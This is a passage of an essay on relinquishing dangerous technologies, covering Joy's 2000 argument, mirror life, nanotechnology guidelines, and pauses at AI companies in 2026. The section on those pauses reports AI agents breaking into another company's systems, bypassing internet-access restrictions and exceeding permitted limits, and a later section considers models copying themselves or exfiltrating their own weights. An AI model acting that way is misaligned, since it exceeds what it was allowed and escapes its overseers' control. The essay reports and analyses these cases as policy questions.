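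In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism without good evidence that it would be safe. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until they analysed the danger. They thought the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments.

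Nobody has built a mirror organism, and no treaty forbids one. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that scientists are pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news), a secondhand account in Russian, adds that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026, that the research organisation RAND published a strategy in July to prevent the creation of mirror life, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. It also reports that British science advisers have raised a doubt about the danger, because the reversed molecules that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system could also make it worse at infecting cells.

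The biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea, but *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing it is harder than this agreement suggests. The difficulty comes from the commercial promise of mirror molecules, which are harmless by themselves and may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the cell part that assembles proteins, would let companies make such drugs more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The proposed restraint is therefore fine-grained relinquishment, which here means giving up mirror organisms but not mirror molecules. Giving up the organisms means losing almost nothing today, but it will mean losing more if useful products come to depend on the same tools.

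All three restraints held while demand was weak. That fits Joy's claim but does not test the hard part, whether restraint holds when a great deal of money is at stake.

### Collections of technologies that people held back

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases of resisted technological temptation. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did without it because it would harm others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated.

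Geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet has been held back despite its large potential value. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has prevented most of the research needed before it could be used. Other cases are nuclear power, which some countries have banned or made very expensive, and "challenge trials", which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. AI Impacts thinks such trials could have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives.

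These sums are enormous, but they measure benefits to society rather than company revenue. No company can charge the whole world for cooler weather. A vaccine maker would have gained little from finishing a month sooner, since the demand would still have been there a month later. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives uncertainty about who could capture the value as the biggest reason to doubt the whole set. This concern applies less to states. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would benefit a single large country by tens of billions of dollars a year, which is more than the direct cost.

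Nuclear power is the most useful of the three for testing Joy's argument, because people buy electricity. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear plants in 2010, decided in 2011 to close them all, and shut the last in 2023. This dependence did not prevent the closure, although it probably helps explain why closing the plants took twelve years. Buyers hardly notice how their electricity is generated, so other sources could replace the lost supply. Restraint can also weaken demand over time. New technologies usually get cheaper as firms build more of them, and AI Impacts argues that opposition and strict rules slowed this process in nuclear power from about 1970, leaving many plants unable to compete.

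The group also points out that people blame a regulatory board for approving a trial in which a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it for the deaths that a delay causes. This gives some officials a reason to resist even a very profitable technology.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are on the group's list of plausible cases that it has not investigated, and they may be a better counterexample to Joy than any of the three. Companies sold them worldwide for use in refrigerators and spray cans. After scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to limit them and later to phase them out, and production has almost ended. Customers wanted cold food, and other chemicals could provide it. Strong demand for a result does not protect a technology if something else gives the same result.

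AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then picked promising ones. This is a reasonable way to show that restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because nobody counted the cases in which people gave in to temptation.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected far more examples, about 160 candidates by his count, though many still need analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that scatter radioactive dust, an early Soviet computer network and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas argues that such lists are too short because people forget proposals that nobody built.

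Maas is probably right about that, but many forgotten projects would never have worked, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether a project ended through restraint or failure. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Most of his modern examples are military or state projects that a single owner could end with one decision. He lists the conditions that seem to have helped: a long and uncertain road to the finished technology, no profitable uses along the way, one institution in charge, and public dislike. He thinks these are weak or missing for AI. The early history of AI supports his view. In the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", and the field later recovered with money from companies.

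Individual AI projects do get cancelled, and *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" and found 143 cases. They removed 52 that did not involve AI or in which the owner had not really given the system up. Of the remaining 91 systems, 77 were already in use when their owners abandoned them. Ethical concerns such as bias or surveillance contributed to 81 of the 91 cases, and a shortage of money or other resources contributed to only four.

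They also surveyed practitioners and got 28 usable responses, which described 12 abandoned systems and five more that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. The reasons in these 17 cases were quite different, with technical difficulties figuring in 14, a shortage of resources in nine and ethical concerns in only three.

The database and the survey disagree largely because of what each can detect. Systems enter the database through public complaints, so ethical objections are bound to be common there, and outsiders rarely learn about a firm's budget. The survey includes projects that ended without publicity, but it is tiny and relied on volunteers. Both miss systems that a company considered briefly and never started. Chappidi and Singh also found that owners often bring systems back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued running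 them in Pittsburgh. In all of these examples, the owners gave up a product rather than a technology, and other firms could go on selling similar products.

### Pauses at AI companies in 2026

When AI Impacts compared its cases with AI, it put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon alone had planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Few civilian technologies have had so much money behind them, so restraint would be hard for the leading AI companies.

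Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in the race model behaves similarly, since its precautions depend on its lead. Anthropic's earlier pledge was in effect a conditional moratorium. Whether it pauses now depends partly on other companies' progress, so in a close race the pledge may never apply.

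The pauses that did happen came after accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

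The idea of a deliberate slowdown was spreading at the same time. In July, employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. Evaluators are a form of control, and a company that has them can keep building. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release was consistent with the essay, since Amodei had asked companies to slow down together and they had not agreed to. But it shows that a firm gives up little by calling for restraint that depends on its rivals.

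OpenAI went further later that month. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that the company would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the decision to incidents during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had better safeguards. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, then relayed a report that the company had dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits.

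Both of OpenAI's halts in training were moratoriums. One lasted two weeks, and the other will end when OpenAI itself judges that a condition has been met. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a delay, since the company can still release the model or a corrected version. None of these steps is relinquishment, which only the campaigns to prohibit superintelligence come close to demanding.

As of 7 October, there was no public report that OpenAI had lifted the September pause. Its competitors did not wait, and on 30 September Google announced its next leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, though with restricted access at first. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). The model may have written them before the pause, so they are not evidence of whether it is still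 in force, but they illustrate that a company can profit from a model without selling access to it.

These events count against the strongest version of Joy's claim, because OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work despite its huge revenues. However, the harm came early and from its own systems, without the usual delay between benefit and harm. OpenAI also gave up much less by halting this work than it would have by giving up the technology. It kept its staff, models and customers, and could expect to catch up if the pause was short. A company that paused alone for a long time would face far more pressure, and no leading AI company has yet tried this.

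## The costs of relinquishment and the case against it

If everyone gave up a whole technology, patients, poor countries and perhaps people not yet born would lose its benefits. Joy acknowledged some of this loss, since he expected genetic engineering to yield treatments for most diseases and thought the GNR technologies together could lengthen life, but he judged that these benefits did not justify the danger. His critics answered that he had underestimated the loss and that relinquishment would not make people much safer.

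### Forgone benefits and lives lost to delay

In his reply of October 2000, Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the techniques. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS drugs. He thought people could not keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad, because medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a rich economy. He took this point from Kaczynski, whom he quoted at length, and disagreed with him only about whether the benefits outweighed the harm. He added that giving up technical progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation. That is true of a company or nation that stops alone, but if all stopped together, they would all be poorer without any of them falling behind.

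The philosopher Max More put the moral case more strongly in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people overlook because it happens one person at a time. He also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and may avoid an infinite loss. By the same reasoning, relinquishment is a good bet if it requires little sacrifice and greatly reduces the risk of extinction, but More thought it would deprive billions of people of their health and had practically no chance of working.

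More was right that Joy never estimated the cost of relinquishment. But much of what the two critics feared losing did not depend on the most dangerous technologies. Engineered bacteria can make insulin without self-replicating nanomachines, and chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror organisms. Other benefits could come later, once the technology was safer.

"Later" is no help to people who die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what they lose. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work, could cure disease and ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a probability x of killing everyone at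 once. Launching it still raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research advances, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. This version gives everyone the same constant risk of death, which is 2.5% a year if life expectancy is 40 years. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by about two percentage points. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to less than 1% of the world's population a year, because most people are not old. At the real death rate, a reduction of about half a point would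 justify the first year of waiting. A constant death rate therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay, though not of one that lasts for decades.

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive. In an online discussion of the paper, he said that he would not endorse this view all things considered. A commenter objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65.

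### Work driven underground

Kurzweil expected a broad ban to drive research underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation and terrorists would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". More called partial relinquishment "unilateral disarmament" and wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that they would know enough to defend themselves against people who ignored the ban.

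A ban would leave fewer people doing the work, but those who continued would probably be more reckless. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 63%. If a ban closes 95 of them and the other five each become ten times as likely to cause a disaster, the chance falls to 41%. If ten continue instead of five, it rises to 65%. The objection that a ban would increase the danger is therefore correct only if enough people can continue in secret.

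Secret work is usually slower, because people who are hiding cannot recruit openly or learn from other laboratories' failures. They also get much of their knowledge and tools from others. Members of Aum Shinrikyo had learned their science at universities, and whoever released WannaCry used a tool that a government agency had developed. If open research stopped, groups like these would have less to draw on. Kurzweil does not account for this when he predicts that underground work would go on "unimpeded."

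A state can hide far more than a terrorist group can. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept growing after the American one closed, which is the situation that More feared.

How well a ban works also depends on what the work requires. A ban on writing malicious software would hardly slow criminals, who need only a laptop, but it would stop honest programmers from testing their own defences. A ban on training frontier AI would be much harder to evade because a hidden group would need thousands of advanced chips, but it would do nothing about models whose weights are already public. Biology lies between the two. Exempting defensive research, as Nixon did, preserves the knowledge defenders need, but some people with that knowledge may misuse it.

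### Enforcement and freedom

More also objected to the force that a broad ban would require. Past rulers who wanted to limit knowledge had burned books and put science under state control, and he thought such coercion would turn Joy's "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia".

The physicist Freeman Dyson raised a similar objection when he debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, where the organisers had asked him to take an extreme libertarian position. In his account of the debate, published in *The New York Review of Books* in February 2003, he agreed that the dangers were real but rejected Joy's remedies. Joy had proposed an oath for scientists, an international body to examine new technologies and stricter liability for companies in a *Washington Post* article. Dyson objected to two further proposals, to put dangerous knowledge under international control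 and to stop seeking the most dangerous knowledge, which he called censorship.

Dyson's model was *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 argument against the licensing of books. Religious wars were devastating Europe, so Parliament had good reason to think a book could get people killed. Milton accepted that the authorities could act against a book after it had done harm, but he opposed letting them block its publication. Dyson suggested reading "experiment" where Milton wrote "book".

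The analogy with books is weak for the most dangerous technologies. A book does harm only through readers, who can reject it, and other people have time to reply, whereas a contagious virus can do harm without persuading anyone. Punishing the person who released it would come too late if it had already killed a large part of humanity. Dyson also praised biologists for adopting guidelines in the 1970s that forbade the most dangerous gene-splicing experiments outright. Those guidelines stopped experiments before they had done any harm, and Milton argued that books should not be stopped in this way. Dyson could reply that the biologists agreed to the guidelines voluntarily, but then he would be objecting to compulsion, not to limits on inquiry as such.

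How much compulsion a ban needs depends on whether the technology requires a scarce material or facility that inspectors can monitor. International inspectors can monitor fissile material by visiting nuclear plants, and they have no reason to enter private homes. If a dangerous technology needs only common laboratory equipment, inspectors may have to look almost everywhere. Joy admitted that verification would reduce people's privacy and "freedom of action". But keeping the technology may reduce their privacy too. Kurzweil, who wanted to keep it, listed computer-assisted police surveillance among the protections people would need.

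### Whether dangerous technologies are inevitable

In More's view, six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that offered both wealth and weapons, and he pointed to the spread of the atomic bomb. Kurzweil called nanotechnology the "inevitable result" of a trend toward smaller devices in every industry. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) states this idea more exactly as the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops.

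A technology is possible in this sense if physical laws and the available materials allow it. The conjecture is about capabilities, so giving up one design would not refute it if another design provided the same capability. Bostrom argues that research in other fields either opens an indirect route to a neglected capability or makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The falling cost of training an AI model of a given ability is an example of the second.

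Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people never obtain it, however long they try. Or it might require a technology that people could develop but never do, even though science continues elsewhere. The second case would be a successful permanent relinquishment, so anyone who uses the conjecture to prove that relinquishment must fail has assumed the conclusion. Bostrom doesn't do this; he presents it as a conjecture and allows that someone might find the general idea plausible but think it has exceptions.

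Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify when a technology will be built. Suppose somebody has a 10% chance of building a dangerous technology in any given year, and a ban cuts this to 1%. Somebody will almost certainly build it eventually in both cases, but the median wait rises from about 7 years to about 69. People could use the extra 62 years to prepare defences.

Bostrom adds that the effects of a technology depend on the order in which inventions arrive, on laws and culture, and on people's choices. A fast way of making vaccines is much more useful if it arrives before an engineered virus than after it. The effects also depend on who builds the technology, since a team with a safe lead can take more precautions than one in a close race. Having a capability also does not mean that anyone will use it.

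### Whether society can correct its course

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accuse him of "tunnel vision" for following technology into the future while leaving out the governments, courts, protesters and customers who would react to it. They also mock futurists for skipping the intermediate steps, counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million".

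*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer reply, describes technology and society as evolving together. In 1974 nuclear experts predicted 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but protest, regulation and technical trouble kept the number to about 100. Genetically modified food seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, then met boycotts and lawsuits. Licensing one engineered maize, StarLink, earned its maker less than $1 million, while dealing with contaminated crops cost hundreds of millions.

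Brown and Duguid also warn against exaggerating a threat. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population would outgrow food. By his reasoning, there would be 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Malthus's error harmed people because his argument was used to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

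In their first reply, they also call Malthus's prediction "self-unfulfilling", meaning that his warning helped to prevent what he feared. But in their second they credit more productive farms and smaller urban families, and since neither was a response to Malthus, his warning probably had little effect. Y2K, which they mention in passing, is a better example, because warned programmers repaired software that could not handle the year 2000. But if warnings work by making people act, people may act by relinquishing a technology. Brown and Duguid concede that Joy was right to raise the alarm. They mainly object that he relied on scientists refusing to do dangerous work, when society needed new institutions. Joy had also called for inspections, so the objection is only partly fair.

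Dyson cited the pause in gene-splicing experiments as evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, calling it "a shining example of responsible citizenship". He remembered biologists stopping all such experiments for ten months, although the moratorium covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months. His broader point is still sound, since the experiments caused no known serious harm to public health in the following 25 years. He also argued that the Biological Weapons Convention was worth having despite Soviet cheating, because without it nobody would have legal grounds to complain about a weapons programme. Joy offered the same treaty as a model of relinquishment, so he and Dyson disagreed about limiting research but not about banning weapons.

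Most of the corrections in this debate came after people had survived some harm. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped slow nuclear power, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed break-ins by its own agents. Such correction is useless if the first failure is irreversible. Joy feared that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly, and that people who did the right thing only as a last resort might "lose the chance to do it at all".

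Brown and Duguid expected more warning because early self-replicating machines would be fragile and depend on carefully controlled surroundings, which people could change or shut down. This is a good argument about nanomachines, but a poor one about viruses because the surroundings a human virus depends on are human bodies. Brown and Duguid accepted that releasing a dangerous organism would be grave, but doubted it would end society.

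The gene-splicing moratorium is the best evidence that people can change course before any harm occurs. But only a few laboratories had to agree to it. If any one of thousands of competing groups could cause the first disaster, preventing it would require nearly all of them to heed warnings.

### Permanent stagnation

Permanently giving up a key technology could be a greater loss than all the deaths a delay would cause. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that a very advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe. Each year of delay means that some of those people will never exist. If building that civilisation requires a technology that humanity has permanently renounced, nearly all of them will never exist, and humanity could survive for millions of years without achieving most of its potential.

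More objected to such a future for a different reason. He found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and he would not necessarily have chosen relinquishment even if it improved the odds. Evidence about risk cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about values. But knowledge and progress also depend on people surviving, and many of the people who would bear the risk More would accept do not share his values.

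Bostrom advised utilitarians to maximise the chance that humanity eventually gets there rather than to hurry, because the chance matters far more than the speed. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of one year loses roughly a billionth of it. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years. By this reasoning, permanent relinquishment can be a disaster, while a century-long moratorium loses almost nothing and is worthwhile if it makes the outcome even slightly safer. This is almost the reverse of Bostrom's 2026 result, because the earlier argument counts people who do not yet exist.

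Relinquishment is also easier to reverse than extinction. But a ban may be hard to lift after several generations, when people have lost the relevant skills and the officials who enforce the ban have an interest in keeping it. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to any dangers that the technology could have reduced. Bostrom points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose an open-ended treaty against advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

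The stagnation objection applies most strongly to technologies with very broad uses, and AI is the clearest case. It does not apply to anthrax weapons, because nobody's future depends on having them.

### The forecasts of 2000, 26 years later

Joy and his critics based their advice on forecasts, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

| Forecast | Record by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joy: by 2030, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | Specialised AI chips have roughly got there, but ordinary personal computers have not |
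| Joy: molecular electronics "enormously lucrative" within the decade | Wrong; the gains came from silicon |
| Joy: a breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, within 20 years | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: self-replicating nanomachines probably more than 20 years away | Right |
| Joy: intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Not yet due; software is far ahead of robot bodies |
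| More: the prospect of AI "seems to move further away" with every step forward | Wrong |
| More: genetic engineering an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and AI | Wrong about nanotechnology so far; AI is now a leading concern, but so are engineered viruses |
| Kurzweil: enormous gains against cancer and much longer lives | Better cancer treatments, but no great extension of the human lifespan |
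| Brown and Duguid: an uphill road for genetically modified crops | Right about Europe; worldwide, farmers plant more than four times the area of 2000 |
| Brown and Duguid: common sense beyond robots "for a long time to come" | Language models now show a good deal of it, though robots still struggle with everyday physical tasks |

Brown and Duguid made the most instructive mistake. In 2000 they wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language or common sense of a five-year-old. They considered artificial life a metaphor rather than a threat, at least until machines could, for example, enter a debate or "engineer a cartel". In 2019 an IBM program debated a human champion, though it lost. The next year Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that pricing programs in a simulated market had learned to keep prices high without communicating. Brown and Duguid had correctly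 identified the main obstacle, which was that machines could not learn in any significant way, but they did not foresee how soon researchers would overcome it.

Joy was closer to the truth about AI, though he was wrong about how it would develop. He feared self-replicating robots, but software that people copy between computers came first.

Nobody is known to have used knowledge alone to cause the kind of mass destruction that Joy feared. This is evidence against the view that such destruction was imminent, but only weak evidence against a smaller risk. If the chance had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 77% chance of avoiding it for 26 years.

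The forecasts overestimated some dangers and underestimated others, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give up a technology early. If governments had acted on them in 2000, they might have banned assemblers that nobody could build and seen no urgent reason to restrain AI. If governments wait until the danger is obvious, a large industry may already depend on the technology.

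## Giving up only the most dangerous part, and building defences

A mistaken ban does less harm if it covers only one dangerous design and leaves the rest of the field alone. Kurzweil's example of fine-grained relinquishment was a guideline from nanotechnologists who were looking for such a design. They had started in February 1999, a year before Joy's essay, at a workshop in Monterey, California. Drexler and Ralph Merkle, another pioneer of the field, took part. In May 2000 the group invited Joy to discuss a draft, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful.

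### The line that nanotechnologists drew

The central rule in the version that the Foresight Institute published that June is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Designers could make a device depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that it could not run outside the factory. They could also program a date on which it stops working. To prevent evolution, they could encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan. The faulty copy would then build nothing, whereas without encryption it might build a slightly different device.

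The guidelines also recommended what Merkle called the broadcast architecture. Living cells carry a complete set of plans for making another cell, and so did the replicator that Drexler first proposed. In the broadcast architecture, one central computer holds the plans and transmits instructions to many tiny machines, which carry out each step without storing it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Merkle wrote with Robert Freitas, calls this "inherently safe" because a machine that loses the signal can do nothing. The machines are also simpler to build without a memory, which gives designers a practical reason to choose this design.

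The book compares the arrangement to a cell, whose nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. But a cell copies its nucleus when it divides, so each new cell has its own transmitter. Kurzweil therefore considers the broadcast architecture impossible in biology, at least until engineers can replace DNA. The "vitamin" safeguard has worked better in biology. In 2015 teams led by George Church and Farren Isaacs altered *E. coli* bacteria to need an artificial amino acid, and Church's team found no survivors among about a trillion cells deprived of it. A virus would be harder to restrain in this way because it takes its supplies from its host.

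Chris Phoenix and Drexler then argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that manufacturers would not need free-living replicators. In their factory, tiny specialised tools fixed in place make small parts, and larger machines join these into bigger ones until the product is large enough to use. A factory can make the parts for a second factory, so output can still grow exponentially, but no machine inside it can copy itself. The Foresight Institute said that a machine taken out of the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". A replicator that had to find its own energy and materials would be more complicated and less efficient. The institute's 2004 guidelines accordingly told designers not to use self-replicating machines, whereas the earlier version had only required that replicators be unable to survive in the wild.

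If Phoenix and Drexler are right, manufacturers lose almost nothing by giving up the free-living replicator. Someone who wants one as a weapon would still have a reason to build it. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admits that a determined group might be able to build one with considerable difficulty, and that a sophisticated adversary can get around most built-in controls.

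The guidelines reject a broad ban on the grounds that even one that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. The guidelines have the same weakness, since they bind only people who choose to follow them. But those people keep nearly all the useful products, so fewer of them have a reason to cheat than under a ban, and they keep the skills needed to defend themselves against anyone who does. This is untested because nobody has built either the factory or the replicator. Even so, Jacobstein reports that talk of long-term risks and possible regulation made it hard to get the guidelines accepted.

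### What makes a line hold

States have made a similar distinction with lasers, a technology that does exist. In 1995 they agreed to a protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people but lets surgeons and engineers keep using lasers. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a survey of attempts to steer technology, notes that this was the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. Armies gave up little, since they had many other ways to disable an enemy. Some have since developed lasers that only dazzle, which partly circumvents the protocol.

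The United States had less success in the 1990s, when it tried to restrict exports of strong encryption. That restriction was also clearly defined, but anyone could copy the code, and businesses needed encryption to trade over the internet. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when few people want the technology, when it needs large and visible facilities or its use is obvious, and when one authority makes the decisions. A fine-grained ban can meet the first condition even in a very profitable field, if customers are not paying for the dangerous design.

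### Whether AI has such a line

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule is close to the Foresight rule but is harder to apply.

Of the two, self-replication is the better candidate. Hardly any customer needs a model that copies itself onto other people's computers, so companies would lose little by forgoing it. But a model that can write code, rent servers and move files for its user can use the same skills to copy itself. The UK AI Security Institute (2025), a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success in simplified tests of self-replication rose from about 5% to about 60% between 2023 and 2025. Developers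 can forbid self-replication and try to prevent it, but they cannot remove the ability without giving up much of what makes the model useful.

A company can keep an AI model's weights on its own servers and send users only the output, which is roughly equivalent to the broadcast architecture. Users then have no weights to copy, and the company can switch the model off. This protection ends if the company publishes the weights or someone steals them. It could also end if the model gained access to its own weights and sent them elsewhere.

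Autonomous self-improvement is a worse candidate for relinquishment because it has no clear beginning. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, and people's share of the work can shrink gradually. The companies also badly want to automate their research. A nanotechnology firm could ignore free-living replicators and still have the better factory, but an AI company that gave up automated research would expect to fall behind its rivals.

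A limit on the size of training runs is easier to define, since training takes chips that inspectors may be able to count. However, size is only a proxy for danger. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, as in the estimates Barnett cites, a fixed limit will allow more capable models every year. Lowering the limit over time would avoid this but would also restrict more and more ordinary users.

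### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002, Bostrom proposed another approach, differential technological development, which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. This approach does not require anyone to stop a technology forever, so it could work even if the technological completion conjecture is true.

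In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) take the response to climate change as their model, since governments have deliberately advanced low-emission technologies ahead of others. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. A substitute does the same job with less risk, such as a wind farm in place of a coal plant. A safety technology makes the risky one less harmful, such as equipment that captures a coal plant's carbon dioxide. A defensive technology, such as a sea wall, limits the damage.

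Consider how this might work for an engineered virus, using invented figures. Suppose that in ten years a small team will be able to make an airborne virus that each infected person passes to three others. The outbreak will shrink only if that number falls below one. Vaccines could achieve this, but only after defenders have identified the virus. Cleaner indoor air works against any airborne virus, including one that nobody has seen before. If 90% of infections happen indoors, and filters and ultraviolet lamps prevent three-quarters of those, each infected person will infect

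3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 0.98

others, and the outbreak will slowly die out. A virus that would otherwise spread to six people would still reach about two, but the slower spread would leave more time to make a vaccine.

Now suppose that the virus will arrive in year ten but installing the equipment will take fifteen years, leaving people exposed for five. Governments could place large orders early and finish installation in twelve years. They could also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which might delay the virus until year thirteen. The defence would then be ready a year before the virus, without closing a field of research.

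The example assumes that people know which danger is coming and can change the dates. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, which is probably right. Protective research can also speed up the danger. Safety researchers helped develop a method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to make AI do what people want. The method also made chatbots much more useful, and the money that followed sped up the whole field.

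John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued against a ban because governments could not verify compliance, and because countries that obeyed it would leave the technology to those that did not. He wanted governments to fund AI designed with safeguards, with expert panels choosing the projects, as the National Institutes of Health does for medical research. If safe AI arrived first, it could help people deal with dangerous AI.

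The point about verification was stronger in 2010, when a researcher could do leading work on ordinary computers. Training a frontier model now takes a data centre that is hard to hide. His positive proposal depends on safe AI being different enough from dangerous AI to overtake it. If developers build the most powerful system first and work out how to control it afterwards, paying for faster progress may bring the danger sooner. Grants for safeguards alone avoid this problem better than grants for AI in general, though the example of training on people's ratings suggests that even safeguard grants can have side effects.

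### Computer viruses and the argument over shields

Differential development is worthwhile only if defences can work, and Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about whether they can. Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a test case. When these self-replicating programs first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers responded with what he called an "immune system", which improved along with the viruses. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks, but gave no source for the figure.

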